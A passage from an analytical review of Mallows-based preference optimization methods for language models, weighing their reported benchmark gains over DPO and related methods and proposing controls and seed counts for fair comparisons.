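The unrounded percentages are consistent with samples of about 150 or 300 prompts. With 300 prompts and no ties, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.7 points, and seven of the 12 leads are smaller than that. All 12 leads favour MallowsPO, which is some evidence of a real advantage. But they are far from independent, because they come from only four MallowsPO configurations and two DPO ones, each tested on three sets of prompts.

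Chen and colleagues also conclude that MallowsPO's advantage grows on unfamiliar prompts. The Kendall version's average lead does rise, from 3.8 points on HH to 7.0 on the other datasets, but the Spearman version's hardly changes, from 4.2 to 4.7.

When the reward model ArmoRM replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the Spearman version's win rate on HH at β = 0.1 rose from 57.7% to around 70%. In one printed example, a prompt asks about gifts for a grandmother who likes knitting. The DPO model keeps returning to a sweater with a Bible verse on it, while the MallowsPO models give short lists of ideas. This suggests that some of MallowsPO's gain may come from less repetition, which has little to do with whether people disagree about the prompt.

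### A small gain on Llama 3

For a larger test, Chen and colleagues generated five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each prompt in UltraFeedback. They scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM and used the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge, by default GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate.

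Chen and colleagues compared DPO with the Spearman version at six combinations of β and learning rate. Their length-controlled win rates were:

| β | Learning rate | DPO | MallowsPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 37.14% | 37.37% | +0.23 |
| 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 40.08% | 41.08% | +1.00 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 27.42% | 29.65% | +2.23 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 36.09% | 37.66% | +1.57 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.56% | 39.75% | −0.81 |
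| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 42.55% | 43.10% | +0.55 |

MallowsPO scored higher than DPO in five of the six settings, and its average gain across all six was 0.8 points. Changing β and the learning rate moved DPO's score by as much as 15 points. The gain was largest in the setting where both methods scored lowest, and the gain was 0.55 points in the setting where both scored highest.

The standard deviations in that best setting are 0.79 for DPO and 0.77 for MallowsPO. They probably reflect the choice of questions rather than variation between training runs, because the standard deviations for the raw win rate are about 1.5, close to those in *AlphaPO* (2025), which defines them as variation over instructions. Chen and colleagues repeated this setting with ten random seeds and found a higher average, a higher best score and less variation for MallowsPO. If scores varied by 0.8 points from seed to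 seed, ten runs of each method would give the difference a standard error of 0.36, so a gain of 0.55 would be about one and a half standard errors. A small improvement is therefore plausible but not certain.

The gains were larger when Chen and colleagues added the prompt weight to other methods. IPO's score rose from 43.38% to 44.73% and SimPO's from 50.04% to 51.89%, again with an error of about 0.8 points on each.

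### The prompt weight in a larger combination

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, tested the prompt weight as one of seven possible additions to DPO, under the name contextual scaling. Three of them also worked on MallowsPO, so this is a useful ablation but not an independent replication. They used the same base model, prompts and reward model, and had both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge the AlpacaEval answers. Adding the weight changed the win rates by these amounts, in percentage points:

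| Added to | GPT-4, length-controlled | GPT-4, raw | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.74 | −0.85 | +2.28 | −0.06 |
| DPO with length normalization | +1.65 | −0.01 | +0.51 | −0.74 |
| The full combination | +3.14 | +2.04 | +0.57 | −0.26 |

Length normalization divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. The full combination also has a blended reference model and an adjusted warm-up.

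Adding the weight to plain DPO, which repeats the MallowsPO experiment, helped under one judge and hurt under the other. Zhao and colleagues count this as an improvement because the four changes average +0.16, but an effect that small could easily be noise. The strongest evidence for the weight in any of these experiments comes from the full combination, where the score rose from 48.52% to 51.66%. With errors of about 0.8 on each score, that gain is nearly three standard errors. Under the Llama judge, however, there was almost no gain. The weight was also the last component added, and Zhao and colleagues searched for good settings as they built up the combination, so extra tuning may have contributed.

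Length normalization alone raised DPO's length-controlled score by 2.39 points under GPT-4 and 3.59 under Llama. A developer with time for only one change to DPO has better evidence for length normalization.

### Mallows-RMJ against DPO

Tang and Feng tested the smoothed Mallows-RMJ loss, which weights the prompts and changes the shape of the DPO loss. They generated five responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ranked them with a Skywork reward model. For pairwise training, they used the best and worst responses. They also trained on richer feedback, which identified either the best of the five responses or the top two in order.

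GPT-4.1-mini judged three tests. Besides AlpacaEval 2, they were Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical problems, and 1,961 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, for which the opponent was the dataset's own preferred response. All figures are win rates in per cent:

| Training method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
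| DPO, pairs | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| SimPO, pairs | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Multinomial logit, best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

The standard errors are about 0.3 for length-controlled scores, 1.7 for raw AlpacaEval scores, and 1 for the other two tests. On pairs, Mallows-RMJ therefore beat DPO on three measures and lost to it on the fourth, each time by more than chance in the choice of questions would explain. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

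Tang and Feng's top-two method beat IPO by 19.5 points and DPO by 12.8 on raw AlpacaEval. They emphasise the lead over IPO, the strongest baseline outside their framework, because they class DPO and SimPO as special cases of the framework. On the length-controlled score, their method trailed SimPO by 2.2 points.

Comparing Mallows-RMJ with multinomial logit is a better test of the preference model, because multinomial logit extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets and trains on the same choices. With top-two feedback, Mallows-RMJ beat multinomial logit on all four measures, though its 1.4-point lead on Arena-Hard is within the error. With best-of-five feedback, Mallows-RMJ was 2.1 points worse on the length-controlled score and better on the other three. Multinomial logit also achieved most of Mallows-RMJ's raw gain over DPO, so a large raw gain does not require a Mallows model.

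When Tang and Feng split the top-two rankings into all the pairs they imply and trained DPO on those pairs, its length-controlled score fell to 33.0. Training took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for top-two Mallows-RMJ. They also report that the top-two method matched DPO with about 40% of the training data. Extending the feedback to the top three or top four responses did not help much, giving length-controlled scores of 41.1 and 39.9.

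On two other base models, Tang and Feng tested only the top-two version:

| Base model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 58.0 | 56.1 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO | 54.1 | 47.2 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ | 55.6 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 23.3 | 19.9 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 26.3 | 30.1 | 19.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Mallows-RMJ | 29.6 | 37.6 | 16.9 |

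The Mallows-RMJ paper describes its method as consistently better, but DPO has the best length-controlled score on Gemma, and SimPO has the best Arena-Hard score on Mistral. Mallows-RMJ's clearest success is its 6.3-point length-controlled lead over DPO on Mistral. Pairwise Mallows-RMJ has no results on either model, so it isn't clear how much of that lead comes from the richer feedback.

### Longer answers and a second judge

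On Llama 3, pairwise Mallows-RMJ gained 8.5 points over DPO on the raw AlpacaEval score but lost 1.9 on the length-controlled score. The most likely explanation is that it taught the model to write longer answers. Its raw score is 9.4 points above its length-controlled score, whereas DPO's is a point below. Multinomial logit shows the same pattern with smaller gaps of 6.8 and 7.6 points.

Tang and Feng's tables omit response lengths, but their printed examples fit this explanation. Tang and Feng praise the top-two model for explaining why the other options in a vocabulary question are wrong, and for listing more pros and cons of software libraries. Such detail may be useful, in which case a length correction removes credit for some real quality, or it may just appeal to the judge. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on 13B models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number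 of unique tokens in a response. The Arena-Hard and UltraFeedback results have no length correction, so longer answers could explain those gains too.

Longer responses are a poor explanation for the gains from the prompt weight. In MallowsPO's best setting on Llama 3, both the raw and length-controlled scores rose. In RainbowPO, adding the weight to the full combination reduced the average response length from 1,919 to 1,878.

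Tang and Feng also had GPT-5-mini judge the Arena-Hard answers, and most of the advantage on Llama 3 disappeared:

| Training method | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| SimPO, pairs | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 37.2 | 25.8 |

The pairwise version's lead over DPO fell from 3.9 points to 1.5, and the top-two version went from leading by 4.6 points to trailing by 0.1. On Gemma, the top-two version kept a lead of 1.6 points. Judges disagree about which answers are better, and without human ratings there is no way to tell which judge is closer to what users want.

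### Other explanations for the gains

A better benchmark score would support the Mallows account of preferences if the training labels contained human disagreement and the method raised the score by modelling it. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral experiments, a reward model chose the labels, so they contained no disagreement between annotators. The prompt weight may still have raised scores by changing how strongly the model trained on each prompt.

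Other changes to DPO produce gains of similar size or larger without a Mallows model. *AlphaPO* keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and changes how the reward depends on the model's probabilities. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way on ArmoRM labels scored 53.01% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 47.19% with DPO, and gave shorter answers. *MaPPO* (2025), which adds prior knowledge to preference training, reports consistent improvements when combined with DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO. *RE-PO* (2025), which aims to make preference training more robust, raised DPO's length-controlled score from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 trained on MultiPref, the human-labeled dataset with four annotators per pair.

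Baseline scores also differ between papers by more than the gain from MallowsPO. For DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, Chen and colleagues report 42.55%, Zhao and colleagues report 43.65% after further tuning, and *AlphaPO* reports 47.19%, about 4 points above MallowsPO's 43.10%. Plain SimPO scored 51.66% in *AlphaPO*, close to the 51.89% Chen and colleagues report for SimPO with the prompt weight. Comparisons are therefore meaningful only within one paper, and a weak baseline can make an addition look more useful than it is.

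Chen and colleagues leave open why MallowsPO outperforms DPO and how the dispersion index contributes. Tang and Feng reuse their entropy proxy but don't include MallowsPO among their baselines, so they neither replicate its results nor compare the two Mallows methods. The closest independent support is the experiment by Khorasani and colleagues described earlier, in which a learned scale for each prompt beat a fixed one. That scale did not come from entropy, so the result supports weighting prompts differently but is little evidence for the entropy proxy.

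All these Mallows results are for models with at most 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 generation or earlier. They may not hold for newer and larger models, since *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) finds that the ranking of training methods can reverse with model size.

### Missing controls

The most direct test of the dispersion estimates would be to assign the same set of weights to prompts at random and train again with the same settings. If the shuffled weights worked as well as the originals, the benefit would come from varying the training strength, not from identifying the prompts on which people disagree. Zhao and colleagues' ablation compares the weight with no weight, so it can't separate these explanations.

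Training Mallows-RMJ with −log φ(x) set to 1 for every prompt would isolate the effect of the loss shape. A second run could use the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed chance that a label is random, which also limits the influence of wrong labels. If either run matched the full method, developers could skip estimating dispersion. Adding length normalization to the Mallows-RMJ loss would test how much of its raw gain depends on longer answers.

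Another control is to tune β separately for groups of prompts, such as factual questions, requests for advice and creative tasks. MallowsPO-θ amounts to DPO with a different β for each prompt, so a few well-chosen values might achieve the same result. Trying three candidate values for each of three groups means 27 combinations, which takes a lot of compute but is possible on a small model. The developer would have to choose the values on one set of prompts and compare the methods on another, or the extra tuning would favour the grouped version.

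A developer could test the theory itself with the human labels in MultiPref by computing one set of weights from agreement between annotators and another from entropy, then training a model with each. If the Mallows account is right, the model trained with the agreement weights should do at least as well as the other. People should also judge some of the results, particularly for prompts where the two sets of weights differ most.

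All of these tests need enough training runs to detect a small effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, detecting a difference of 0.55 points with 80% probability takes about 33 runs of each method. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.51 points, almost as large as the difference itself.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* shows how to run such a comparison. It tests DPO and 19 variants on school mathematics problems, with five seeds each. Because it compares each variant with DPO, it counts a difference as significant only if p is below 0.0026, or about three standard errors. Pairwise Mallows-RMJ's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard, at about 2.6 standard errors, would miss that threshold even before allowing for variation between training runs. The paper also reports a fault in the data sampler, discovered after the experiments,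 that made one training pipeline produce identical runs for every seed. Developers who repeat a comparison should therefore check that changing the seed changes the trained model.
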